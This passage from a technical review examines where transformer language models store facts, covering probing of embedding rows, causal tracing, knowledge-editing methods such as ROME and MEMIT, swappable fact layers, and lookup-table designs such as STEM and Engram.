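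**Words that work only in the training template.** The seven words in the main experiment had appeared in only one sentence during training. Hewitt and colleagues retrained five of them with ten positive wordings and six negated ones, such as "Give me a not … answer". The table shows the average percentage of the gap closed.

| Test prompt | One training template | Several templates | Several templates and length penalty |
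|---|---|---|---|
| The original sentence | 101% | 94% | 106% |
| One new word, other wordings | 75% | 96% | 105% |
| One new word, negated | 76% | 89% | 91% |
| Two new words | 52% | 76% | 54% |
| Two new words, one negated | 80% | 76% | 89% |

Training on varied wordings made the words more robust, although these runs also took about ten times as many steps. The length penalty helped with single words but removed nearly all the gain on prompts with two. The scores for negated words are less informative than they look, because they are 100 minus the percentage of the gap closed, and a word with no effect would get 100%.

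Africa and Holmes go beyond rewording by also training the model to name the behaviour in a text, recognise it and compare two texts for it. This should tie the word to more than one kind of request.

If the tokenizer splits "Ada Brandt" into "Ada", "Brand" and "t", the engineer can avoid changing those shared embedding rows by giving the whole name a new token. The tokenizer then uses the new row only where the name appears exactly as specified. It still splits "Ms Brandt" and "A. Brandt" into ordinary tokens, along with the typed look-alikes of a new token that Africa and Holmes describe.

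The model can also write "Ada Brandt" as the three old pieces, which it then processes without using the new row. Giving the new token an output row makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Token Distillation* (2025) cites a finding that models are significantly less likely to generate a word if it isn't a single token, so adding a token for her name may also make the model mention her more often. Whenever the old pieces appear, the model can still output "Siemens", because what the body learned about her from those pieces is unchanged.

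## Finding where an ordinary model keeps a fact

Adding a new token for Ada Brandt leaves the old fact in place, so to change that fact, an engineer has to find the parameters that produce the answer "Siemens". Researchers mainly do this by testing what information a vector contains, or by altering the vector and seeing whether the answer changes. The embedding rows are a good place to start, since an engineer could edit a fact stored there by changing a row.

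### What the embedding rows contain

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict an attribute from a vector. To test whether embedding rows contain the country of a city, for example:

1. Collect tokens that are names of cities, with the right country for each.
2. Look up each token's row, without running any layer of the transformer.
3. Train the probe on some of the cities.
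4. Test it on the others.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a dataset of people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages for probing language models. For people, it includes country of birth, gender, religion and occupation. Another language model, Claude, supplied the facts. A filter dropped any entity with an uncertain attribute, but a few labels are probably still wrong.

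A high probe score means little without a control task, in which the researcher gives every word a random label and trains the same probe on these labels. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which probes hidden states, notes that if the same words appear in training and testing, a probe can do well on the control task by memorising each word's random label. This problem is worse for embedding rows because a token has the same row wherever it appears, so the training and test tokens must not overlap.

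When the training and test tokens don't overlap, no probe can predict random labels, so a random-label control is too easy to beat. A probe for countries might beat it only because country names begin with a capital letter. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses stricter controls for the output rows of Pythia-160M, a small open model, with categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. One control is a probe that gets only superficial features of each token, such as its frequency, length and capitalisation. The others use random tokens with similar features, or shuffle the labels among similar tokens. The same controls would work for input rows.

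Fixed vectors can hold a good deal of information about the world. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used word vectors from older programs such as Word2Vec, which learn from the words that appear near each word and give it one vector for all contexts. A linear probe on the average of the word vectors in each name predicted the coordinates of places with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, and historical figures' years of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Earlier probes on the hidden states of Llama 2 reached 0.88 to 0.91 for places.

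Much of the language models' advantage was in putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Barenholtz closed most of the remaining gap by using a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, which gave every place or person its own vector. These vectors matched Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on years of death. A table with one row per person could therefore hold a good deal about each one.

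An ordinary embedding table doesn't have such rows. Pythia's tokenizer splits 97% of the names in this test into several tokens, with a median of three. The Word2Vec results also show only what a fixed vector can contain, and a language model's own rows may contain less. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) clustered such rows, inspected the clusters by hand, and found a wide range of information about word meaning.

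*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) gives the most direct measurement for facts about particular people. Geva and colleagues compared a vector with every token in the vocabulary, took the 50 best matches and counted how many were attributes of the subject. A subject's name can span several tokens, as with the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name has four: "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The table gives the average percentages for the embedding rows alone.

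| Vector | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| The best single row in the name | 19.3% | 28.6% |
| The average of all rows in the name | 4.1% | 11.5% |

The figures in the first row overstate how much the embedding table stores, since they use whichever piece of the name scored highest. Both sets of figures are well below the rates the team found in higher layers. The embedding for "Ada" probably encodes that the name usually belongs to a woman, but information about Ada's employer has to come from the transformer body.

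### How the body joins the pieces of a name

The early layers of the body combine the pieces of a word into a vector for the whole word. This process, called detokenization, happens over several layers, according to earlier work that *Token Distillation* cites. The embedding row for "able" has no special connection with "palatable", but after a few layers the vector at that token's position can represent the whole word.

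The order of the text determines where this happens. A position can't attend to later ones, so the vector for "Ada" can't contain anything about "Brand", and the final "t" is the first position where the model can use the full name.

*Token Distillation* uses this to make better embedding rows for new tokens. It trains each new row to bring the hidden states that follow as close as possible to those the model computes from the old pieces. The row then contains some of what the body would otherwise compute, which an average of the old rows can't provide.

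### Causal tracing

A probe can show that a vector contains information about Siemens, but not that the model uses it. Causal tracing tests this by interfering with the model. Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the method, which needs three kinds of run:

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on "Ada Brandt works for" and save the vector at every position and layer.
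2. **Corrupted run.** Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Ada", "Brand" and "t". The probability of "Siemens" should collapse.
3. **Patched run.** Repeat the corrupted run, but replace one vector at one layer with the saved clean vector. Measure how much of the probability of "Siemens" returns.

The researcher repeats the third step for every position and layer, which takes 60 runs for five tokens and twelve layers. The effect of a vector is

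P(Siemens, patched) − P(Siemens, corrupted).

Suppose the probability is 0.60 in the clean run, 0.04 in the corrupted run and 0.34 after restoring the vector at "t" in layer 5. The effect is 0.30, which is over half of the 0.56 drop caused by the noise. Researchers can also restore only the output of attention or of the feed-forward layer to measure the effect of each separately.

Meng and colleagues averaged the results for GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, over 1,000 factual statements. The last token of the subject had a strong effect over a range of layers, and the feed-forward layers in the middle of the model contributed heavily to it. The pattern remained when they also added noise to the token after the subject, so it didn't depend on the subject's last token being the last one with noise.

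Results for individual facts often differ from the average. For the French aristocrat Madame de Montesson, the decisive token was "Madame", and for some other names no single token had a strong effect. Causal tracing is therefore better evidence about facts in general than about any one fact. Integrated gradients, another way to attribute a prediction to parts of a model, gave scattered results without the same pattern.

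A restored vector can affect the answer through any later part of the body, so *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) tested which parts matter in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. Holding the attention outputs at the subject's last token at their corrupted values, so that the restored vector couldn't act through them, hardly changed the results. Holding the feed-forward outputs there at their corrupted values instead removed much of the effect of restoring vectors in the early layers, which suggests that the feed-forward layers supply the missing information.

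But a feed-forward layer that matters for an answer doesn't have to contain a fact. *Uncovering Interpretable Structures in Pretrained Language Models*, another chapter of Chen's thesis, finds that some feed-forward layers seem to do simple grammar, such as adding "-ly" to the preceding token.

### From the name to the answer

Causal tracing finds important vectors but doesn't explain how the employer gets from the name to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues studied this by blocking attention between chosen positions and checking whether the answer suffered. They describe three steps, which would look like this for Ada Brandt:

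1. At "t", the early feed-forward layers add many attributes of Ada Brandt to the vector, such as her profession, her city and her employer. The team calls this enrichment.
2. Information about the relation, "works for", reaches the last position, "for".
3. In later layers, attention at "for" picks out the employer from the enriched vector at "t" and copies it to the last position, where the output head turns it into "Siemens".

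This account explains why tracing finds two important places, the end of the name and the end of the prompt. It also explains why attribute rates are so much lower in the embedding rows than in higher layers, since enrichment happens after the embedding rows.

The third step suggests that feed-forward layers aren't the only place a model stores facts. Each layer has several attention units, called heads, that work in parallel. Geva and colleagues found that the heads that extract the attribute often have mappings from subjects to attributes in their own parameters, so in those cases attention contributes some of the fact itself.

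### Why tracing doesn't show where to edit

Tracing became popular partly because it seemed to show which layer to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-J. They traced each fact to see which layers restored its answer, then edited the fact at various layers. A fact's tracing result was almost useless for predicting the best layer to edit. The layer number alone was a much better predictor.

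This is a serious objection, but it doesn't show that tracing is wrong about where the information is. Each layer adds its outputs to the vector it receives:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ,

where hₗ is the vector after layer l, aₗ the output of attention and mₗ the output of the feed-forward layer. When a researcher restores h₅, this also restores everything that layers 1 to 4 had added. A strong effect at layer 5 therefore doesn't mean that the weights of layer 5 hold the fact.

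An edit, by contrast, can succeed at a layer that never held the old fact. For example, an edit to layer 3 or layer 8 can add a large vector for "Bosch" that outweighs whatever the other layers contribute for "Siemens", as long as the addition happens before attention reads the vector at "t". The old information may therefore still be in the model after the edit.

Hase and colleagues also tried kinds of editing that are closer to what tracing measures. In one, the edited model had to give its original answer even with noise on the subject. The tracing results helped predict success in this case, but the layer number predicted it much better. An engineer choosing a layer is therefore better off making trial edits at several layers and measuring the results. Tracing remains useful for choosing the position, since the last token of the name stands out on average in several models.

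### Whether attention stores facts too

Newer work finds a larger role for attention. In *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced 1,000 prompts in Qwen2.5-7B. As in the older models, the feed-forward layers had their strongest effect in the middle of the model, at the subject's last token. But attention also had a strong effect, which peaked in the first five layers, at the subject's middle and last tokens, and then dropped quickly.

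They measured the effect both by probability and by logit difference, which uses the gap between the scores of the right answer and a common wrong one. If D is this gap, the effect is

(D patched − D corrupted) / (D clean − D corrupted),

so 0 means that restoring the output did nothing and 1 means that it brought the whole gap back. Both measures gave the early peak.

Liu and colleagues conclude that attention stores facts as well as moving information around. The position and timing of the peak also fit a simpler explanation, that early attention is joining the pieces of the name. A model that can't put "Ada", "Brand" and "t" together can't recall anything about her, wherever the fact is stored. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* found a similar early peak in GPT-J and attributes it to recognising the name, because blocking attention at that position barely changed the result. Qwen2.5-7B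 is newer and may work differently, so the same blocking test on Qwen would help decide between the two explanations.

Liu and colleagues also built an editor that changes both attention and feed-forward weights, and report that it beats editors that change only feed-forward weights. This is a good reason to edit both, but it isn't evidence that attention held the old facts. Hase and colleagues showed that an edit can work well in a place that tracing doesn't pick out.

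### Random bodies and meaningless embeddings

All these experiments examine models after ordinary training. Two other experiments froze either the embedding table or the body from the start of training to test how much the rest of the model could learn alone.

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, left the body at its random initial weights and trained only the token embeddings, the position vectors and the output head. The models still learned to add numbers, check whether brackets match, recall an item from earlier in the prompt and memorise associations between tokens. Since the body never changed, everything they learned about these associations had to be in the trained vectors on either side of it. The models also produced some passable text, but they were much worse at language than fully trained models of the same size.

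In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkarev (2025) instead built each token's input vector from images of its written characters and froze the whole table. This puts "cat" close to "cut" but gives it no particular relation to "dog". The models still learned to write coherent text, so the body had to learn what the words meant. Bochkarev also reports that they scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, than the same models with trained embeddings. These models were small, and showing that freezing the table is an advantage would require testing larger ones.

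When only the token vectors can change, they store associations, and when the input table is fixed, the rest of the model learns word meanings. The table and the body can therefore each do some of the other's work, so the division of labour in an ordinary model is learned. The body is harder to replace, though. A model with a meaningless input table can still learn language fairly well, while one with a random body learns it badly. Developers who want facts stored in a particular place have to arrange this before or during training.

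### Swapping a whole layer of facts

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) put all of a small transformer's facts into one feed-forward layer. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* describes how to calculate the weights of such a layer directly from a list of facts. They then replaced the layer with one that held a completely different set of facts. The model gave the new facts with over 99% accuracy, and its loss on other tokens rose by about 3%.

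Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, improved the method and compared it with editing. Their model has a single transformer layer with a width of 256. Its facts are 16,384 pairs of a book and its author, and every title and author's name has its own token. The procedure is:

1. Give every token a random vector and freeze the table.
2. Train a feed-forward layer by itself to turn the vector of each title into the vector of its author.
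3. Freeze this layer, put it into the transformer, and train the rest on sentences such as "The author of 1984 is George Orwell". A small second feed-forward part learns the wording of the sentences.
4. To edit some facts, change the list and train a new fact layer on all of it.
5. Put the new layer in place of the old one and leave everything else alone.

The embedding table in this model contains no facts, although it is far bigger than the fact layer. Its 32,768 rows for titles and authors have 8.4 million parameters, while the fact layer has 3 × 256 × 512, or about 393,000, which is 24 per fact.

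Garcia and colleagues compared swapping with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, three methods that edit facts by adjusting the weights of an existing layer. The score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity, so one very low value lowers it sharply. The last column gives the perplexity after the edit divided by the perplexity before it, measured on all tokens except the authors' names.

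| Facts edited | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Score | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Swapping | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.016 |
| 2% | AlphaEdit | 0.896 | 0.899 | 0.981 | 0.924 | 1.000 |
| 2% | MEMIT | 0.643 | 0.645 | 0.990 | 0.729 | 1.000 |
| 2% | ROME | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.026 | 1.238 |
| 10% | Swapping | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.021 |
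| 10% | AlphaEdit | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0.766 | 0.550 | 1.010 |
| 10% | MEMIT | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 1.002 |
| 10% | ROME | 0.834 | 0.832 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 2.405 |

With 10% of the facts edited, MEMIT changed almost nothing and ROME ruined nearly all the other facts. All three editors edited the exact layer that held the facts, so knowing the right layer was not enough for a good edit.

The mathematics of a simple associative memory suggests why. If kⱼ is the vector of title j and vⱼ the vector of its author, a single matrix can store all the pairs as a sum:

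W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ.

Multiplying W by the vector of title i gives

W kᵢ = vᵢ(kᵢ · kᵢ) + the sum of vⱼ(kⱼ · kᵢ) over all other titles j.

The first term is the right author. The rest is interference from other facts, which is small if the title vectors are nearly perpendicular. Every fact contributes to every number in W, so there is no separate block of weights for *1984*. Changing its author adds (v_new − v_old)kᵢᵀ to W, which also shifts the answer for every title whose vector overlaps even slightly with that of *1984*. One such change does little harm, but the shifts from 1,638 changes, or 10% of the facts, can add up. Training a new layer on the whole list avoids this because it fits all the facts at once. Garcia and colleagues prove that an ordinary feed-forward layer is equivalent to a more elaborate memory of this kind, under a mild mathematical condition.

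The 0.999 score is for a fact layer trained by gradient descent. With a layer whose weights were calculated directly, swapping scored above 0.98 at all three edit sizes, while the best editor reached 0.847 at 10%. The scores in the 2025 paper aren't comparable with these because that paper uses a geometric mean.

### Why swapping is hard in an ordinary model

The comparison gives swapping an advantage because the new layer is trained on the complete list of facts, including those that should stay the same. Nobody has such a list for an ordinary language model. The team also simplified the editors for this task, for example by leaving out the random text that ROME normally puts in front of its prompts.

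Giving each title and author its own token removes another difficulty, because the model never has to join the pieces of a name. The fact layer must still handle slightly inaccurate vectors from attention. Garcia and colleagues tested one layer that had perfect accuracy alone, but when they inserted it into the model, the model reached only about 90%. They solved this by training the layer to reproduce each author's vector closely, instead of only making the right author the best match. Dugan and colleagues found a similar trade-off, in which layers that held more facts were harder for the transformer to use.

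Keeping the facts inside the fact layer was a problem, so the team froze parts of attention and removed the connection that normally carries a vector past it. In another test, the model learned 2 to 8 times as many facts with the same number of parameters when it didn't have to keep working after the fact layer was swapped. Garcia and colleagues suggest that attention was then helping to store them. The result supports this, at least in a one-layer model, and suggests that ordinary training wouldn't keep facts in a replaceable layer.

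To test the method on vectors from a real model, the team recorded the inputs and outputs of a feed-forward layer in the middle of Qwen3 0.6B, then built new layers to reproduce samples of these input-output pairs. The number of parameters the new layers needed grew with the number of pairs roughly as the theory predicts. This shows that the method can handle realistic vectors, but the team didn't edit any facts in Qwen.

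If a model is designed with a separate fact layer, an engineer can cut out that layer instead of cutting between the embedding table and the body. In an ordinary model, the facts are spread over many layers that also do other work, so replacing one of those layers would remove much more than facts.

### How certain the findings are

The tracing experiments cover GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B, the largest of which has about 7 billion parameters. Current open models are often several times larger, and the general pattern may not hold for them in every detail.

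| Claim about ordinary models | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding rows contain word meanings but few facts about people with several-token names | Fairly high | Attribute rates are low in the rows and much higher in later layers |
| The vector at the end of a name is important for recalling facts about it | High on average, low for a single name | Tracing agrees across three models, but individual names differ |
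| Feed-forward layers supply much of the information | Moderate | Blocking them matters more than blocking attention in GPT-J |
| Attention also stores facts | Unsettled | Early attention may only be joining the name's pieces |
| Tracing identifies the best layer to edit | Low | The layer number alone predicts success much better in GPT-J |

For Ada Brandt, the answer "Siemens" most likely comes from a group of early and middle feed-forward layers acting at the "t" token, perhaps with help from attention. Changing any of these layers' weights could also affect the model's answers about Jonas Weber. The search would be easier in a model with a separate memory for names, because a researcher could switch that memory off and see which answers disappear.

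## Building a model that keeps more of its knowledge in lookup tables

Several recent models have a separate memory of this kind, stored in lookup tables much larger than the ordinary embedding table. Developers add these tables mainly for efficiency, since a table can hold billions of parameters while the model reads only a few rows for each token.

The more common way to add parameters without much extra computation is a mixture of experts. It replaces a feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router's choice depends on the hidden state, so it can't be known until the computation reaches that layer. With a lookup table, the input tokens alone determine which rows are needed, so the program running the model can keep the table in the computer's main memory, which is much larger than the AI processor's memory, and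 fetch those rows while earlier layers are running.

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) added a 100-billion-parameter table to an 8-billion-parameter model and kept the whole table in main memory. This reduced speed by 2.8%, from 6,316 to 6,140 tokens per second.

### A small table for every layer

Most current models use a gated feed-forward layer, which has three matrices instead of two. If x is the vector that enters the layer, the output is

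y = W_d (SiLU(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number, and SiLU(z) is z × σ(z). The gate matrix W_g and the up-projection W_u both expand the vector, and the down-projection W_d returns it to the model's width.

Google's Gemma 3n, a family of small models for devices such as phones, adds a smaller block next to this layer. The block uses per-layer embeddings like those in the smallest Gemma 4 models, with a table P_ℓ for layer ℓ and a row P_ℓ[t] for token t. Leaving out scaling and normalisation, the block adds

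W_d′ (φ(W_g′ x) ⊙ P_ℓ[t])

to the hidden state, where φ is a nonlinear function and all tokens share the two small matrices. Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, note that these rows are short. In Gemma 3n E4B they have 256 numbers, while the ordinary feed-forward layer expands its vectors to 16,384. Even so, a table of this width for Gemma 4's 262,144 tokens has 67 million parameters per layer.

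### STEM: a row in place of a matrix

STEM, the design by Sadhukhan and colleagues, gives the table a larger role. In some layers it removes the up-projection and uses a table row of full width instead:

y = W_d (SiLU(W_g x) ⊙ U_ℓ[t]).

The layer now multiplies by two matrices instead of three, which saves about a third of its computation. The formula can also be written as a sum over the columns vᵢ of W_d,

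y = Σ SiLU(gᵢ) × U_ℓ[t]ᵢ × vᵢ,

where gᵢ is the i-th number in W_g x. The row for "Spain" is therefore a list of weights on columns that all tokens share. If this layer connects Spain with Madrid, the row and the columns hold that connection together, so even here the table doesn't contain the fact by itself.

The team trained models of two sizes, the smaller on 100 billion tokens and the larger on a trillion, and tested them on eight sets of common-sense and science questions. In the table below, "fixed experts" means a mixture of experts in which the token's identity alone determines which expert processes it.

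| Model | Feed-forward layers changed | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M, ordinary | None | 0.37 billion | 0.37 billion | 49.72% |
| 350M, fixed experts | A third | 1.22 billion | 0.37 billion | 50.58% |
| 350M, STEM | A third | 1.14 billion | 0.35 billion | 50.90% |
| 350M, STEM | Half | 1.85 billion | 0.34 billion | 54.20% |
| 350M, STEM | All but the first | 3.25 billion | 0.30 billion | 53.43% |
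| 350M, table replaces the gate | A third | 1.14 billion | 0.35 billion | 49.10% |
| 1B, ordinary | None | 1.50 billion | 1.50 billion | 55.82% |
| 1B, STEM | A third | 6.75 billion | 1.41 billion | 56.63% |

STEM improved the average by about one point while using slightly less computation, but it tripled the small model's total parameters and more than quadrupled the large model's. Fixed experts did nearly as well with a similar total number of parameters.

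The jump to 54.20% is harder to interpret, because the team may not have scored all the small models in the same way. OpenBookQA, one of the eight tests, has 500 questions, so every accuracy on it should be a multiple of 0.2%. The scores for the ordinary model (34.80%) and for STEM in a third of the layers (33.00%) are, but those for the other small models, such as the one with half the layers changed (46.68%), are not. Part of the apparent gain from changing more layers could therefore come from the scoring. Comparing the two large models is safer, because neither of their OpenBookQA scores is a multiple of 0.2%. STEM's gain there was mostly on OpenBookQA, which rose from 39.84% to 45.90%, while two of the eight scores fell.

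### Why the gate needs context

The version with a table in place of the gate did worst of all. The formula suggests why. If G_ℓ[t] is the row that replaces W_g x, the layer computes

y = W_d (SiLU(G_ℓ[t]) ⊙ W_u x).

For any one token, SiLU(G_ℓ[t]) is a fixed vector, so y is a linear function of x. The layer applies the same matrix to x at every occurrence of "bank", and it loses the nonlinear step that would let it process the river and money senses differently.

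In STEM, the row for "bank" is fixed, but the gate changes with context because W_g x depends on the hidden state, which already includes information from the surrounding words. In a sentence about money, the gate can strengthen the numbers in the row that matter for money and weaken those that matter for rivers. Replacing both the gate and the up-projection would be worse still, since the layer would then add the same vector after every "bank".

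This argument is stronger evidence than the 49.10% score, which may have the scoring problem described above. That score is still about 1.5 points below that of the model with fixed experts, whose OpenBookQA result suggests the team scored it the same way. The variant that preserves the most context keeps the up-projection and adds the table row to its output. It scored 50.60%, so the extra matrix brought no visible benefit.

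### Engram: rows for runs of tokens

STEM and per-layer embeddings have one row per token, so Ada Brandt still has no row of her own. Engram, which Cheng and colleagues developed at Peking University and DeepSeek, uses n-grams instead. It works in a few layers only, and at each position it does the following:

1. It merges variants of the same token, such as "Apple" and "apple" after a space. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
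2. It takes the runs of two and three merged tokens that end at this position.
3. It passes each run through eight hash functions, which are fixed calculations that scatter their results almost at random. Each result is a row number in a separate table.
4. It joins the 16 rows into one long vector, e.
5. It multiplies e by two learned matrices to get a key k and a value v.
6. It compares the key with the hidden state h to calculate a gate between 0 and 1: α = σ(N(h) · N(k) / √d). Here d is the model's width, and N rescales a vector so that its numbers have an average square of 1.
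7. It multiplies v by α, mixes in a little from earlier positions, and adds the result to the hidden state.

In "Ada Brandt works for", the three-token run ending at "t" covers the whole name, so the model can look up vectors that depend on "Ada Brandt" before the body has combined the tokens. At "for", the run is "t works for", which has little to do with her, so attention still has to carry her employer to the end of the prompt. Names of four or more tokens don't fit into one run, and the three-token run for "Ms Brandt" leads to a different row than the one for "Ada Brandt".

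Hashing is necessary because about 99,000 merged tokens allow almost 10¹⁵ runs of three, far too many to give each its own row in a table. Different runs therefore share rows, and no row is used only for Ada Brandt. The model can still usually tell runs apart, because two that share a row under one hash function will rarely do so under the other seven.

The gate can correct for some of this sharing. N(h) and N(k) both have length √d, so the expression inside σ is √d times the cosine of the angle between them, apart from learned scales. At a width of 2,560, √d is about 51, so a cosine of 0.1 gives a gate of 0.99 and a cosine of −0.1 gives 0.01. Perpendicular vectors give 0.5, so the gate closes only if the key vector points away from the hidden state.

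Cheng and colleagues plotted the gate values in a trained model and found that they were high at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way", and of the phrase "By the way". The plots show only the clearest of eight gates for each token, so they illustrate what the gates can do but not how they usually behave.

The position of the table in the model also matters. The team tried a table with 1.6 billion parameters at each layer of a 12-layer model in turn. The loss was 1.808 without a table and lowest, at 1.770, with the table at layer 2. Before layer 2, the hidden state contains too little context for the gate to work well. In later layers, the body has already joined many of the tokens. Splitting the table between layers 2 and 6 lowered the loss slightly further, to 1.768. Removing the gate or the merging of token variants clearly hurt the model, while removing the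 mixing with earlier positions in step 7 had little effect.

### Adding n-gram rows at the input

LongCat-Flash-Lite, from the Chinese company Meituan, uses hashed n-grams in a simpler way. It combines their rows with the ordinary token embedding before the first layer, following an earlier method called Over-Encoding. In outline, the vector at position t is

h⁰ = (E[x_t] + Σ W_{n,r} T_{n,r}[z_{n,r}]) / m,

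where T_{n,r} is the table for n-grams of length n and hash function r, z_{n,r} the row number, W_{n,r} a matrix that brings the row to the model's width, and m the number of vectors in the sum. *The COUNT* (2026), which compares this method with one based on counting n-grams, describes a further step. LongCat normalises the combined vector and multiplies it by √d, which makes it larger relative to what the layers add later.

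This design has no gate, so the rows contribute equally in every context, and the body has to filter out whatever doesn't fit. Cheng and colleagues compared it with Engram on a body of 3 billion parameters. Both improved as their tables grew, but Engram improved much more. Engram's own developers ran this test, though the result fits the finding that Engram performs worse without its gate.

According to *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026), n-gram tables hold 31.4 billion of LongCat-Flash-Lite's 68.5 billion parameters, or 46%. The model uses 2.9 to 4.5 billion parameters per token. For comparison, Meituan trained a model of the same size with additional experts in place of all the n-gram parameters.

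### How large the table should be

A developer with a fixed number of parameters has to divide them between experts and the table. Cheng and colleagues measured the best division of the inactive parameters, which they define as the model's total minus those it uses for any one token.

The Engram researchers trained mixture-of-experts models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, about a tenth of which were used for each token. At each size, they removed some of the experts and put the same number of parameters into an Engram lookup table, leaving the total size and the computation unchanged. As the table's share of the inactive parameters grew, the loss fell and then rose. At the larger size, it was 1.7248 with experts only and 1.7109 with about 20% of the inactive parameters in the table. The best share was between 20% and 25% at both sizes. At about 60%, the loss was back to roughly its level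 without a table.

They suggest that a model without a table spends computation on rebuilding fixed phrases, while one with too few experts can't process context well enough. The gain of 0.0139 nats is small, equivalent to a 1.4% reduction in perplexity. Two runs of the much smaller model by Luo and colleagues differed by 0.008 nats just from a change of random seed. But Engram's curve had the same shape at both sizes, and a later pair of models with 27 billion parameters differed by 0.012 nats in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain.

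If main memory is plentiful, the table can be added without shrinking the body. The team attached tables with up to 13 billion parameters to a fixed body of 3 billion, and the loss fell steadily each time the number of rows grew by the same factor.

But a lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that enlarging the n-gram vocabulary kept lowering the loss while accuracy on tests levelled off. With a fixed number of parameters, the division that gave the lowest loss also didn't give the highest accuracy. When Cheng and colleagues enlarged a table from 5.7 to 18.5 billion parameters, most scores rose, but the score on the programming test HumanEval fell from 40.8% to 38.4%. They attribute the drop to too little training. The best share of 20 to 25%, which they measured by loss, may not be the best for every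 task.

### Why reasoning improves too

The two models with 26.7 billion parameters show most clearly what a table adds. In one, a router chooses from 72 experts per layer, while the other has 55 experts per layer and a table with 5.7 billion parameters. Both use 3.8 billion parameters per token and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

| Test | What it covers | Experts only | With Engram | Gain in points |
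|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Facts about people, places and works | 19.2 | 19.4 | +0.2 |
| TriviaQA | General trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 | +1.9 |
| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | 57.4 | 60.4 | +3.0 |
| CMMLU | The same, in Chinese | 57.9 | 61.9 | +4.0 |
| CCPM | Matching lines of classical Chinese poetry | 79.6 | 87.1 | +7.5 |
| BBH | Reasoning in several steps | 50.9 | 55.9 | +5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Difficult school science | 70.1 | 73.8 | +3.7 |
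| HumanEval | Programming | 37.8 | 40.8 | +3.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | +2.4 |

The 3.4-point gain that the paper's abstract lists for MMLU is the gain on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the test. The gains on both versions are smaller than the 5-point gain on BBH.

The gains on TriviaQA and PopQA, where an answer is usually a single fact, were among the smallest. They should have been the largest if the lookup table only stored facts, so the gains on BBH, programming and mathematics need another explanation. The largest gain listed was on poetry, so the results don't simply show that reasoning improved and knowledge didn't. Recognising a line of classical verse depends on fixed sequences of characters, which are what an n-gram table is best suited to store.

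Cheng and colleagues argue that the table saves the early layers work. In an ordinary model, the vector at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" first represents Wales and takes about six layers to represent Diana. An n-gram row can supply some of this information in one step, which leaves more layers for reasoning. To test this, they compared hidden states at the end of names in the two models and found that those at layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the model without a table. The Engram model's early-layer vectors were also closer to its final predictions.

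Attention also seems to benefit. After further training on long texts, the Engram model found 97.0% of the items in a test that hides several in a long passage, and the other model found 84.2%. The team chose a version of the Engram model whose loss matched the other model's before this training.

These results fit the explanation, but similar hidden states don't prove that the freed layers improved the BBH score. The results also count against a simple division, with facts in the table and reasoning in the body. Engram's table probably holds all kinds of common token combinations, including names, idioms and fragments of code, some of which carry facts.

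### Switching the table off

To test what the table does in a trained model, Cheng and colleagues set Engram's output to zero while the model was answering and left the body unchanged. They calculated how much of its original score the model kept on each test.

On factual questions, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its accuracy. It kept the least on TriviaQA, where accuracy fell from 50.7% to about 15%. On reading comprehension, where the text contains the answer, it kept 81% to 93%. The best result was on C3, a Chinese reading test, where accuracy fell from 63.6% to about 59%.

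Reporting results as a percentage of the original score makes performance on multiple-choice tests look more robust, because even random guesses score something. If guessing gives 25% on C3, the model kept about 88% of its lead over guessing. On TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself, guessing gives almost nothing, so correcting for it changes little. The contrast between the two kinds of test remains after this correction.

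Cheng and colleagues conclude that the table is the model's main store of facts. The test clearly shows that factual recall depends on the table, but it is weaker evidence that the table stores the facts, for two reasons.

The body never trained without the table, so removing the table's output gives the later layers unfamiliar vectors, which can cause errors even if those layers hold the facts. The team acknowledges this mismatch and so concentrates on the tests with the clearest results. The mismatch can't explain all the errors, because a general disturbance should have harmed reading comprehension much more than removing the table did. But recalling a fact may be more sensitive to small errors than copying an answer from a text.

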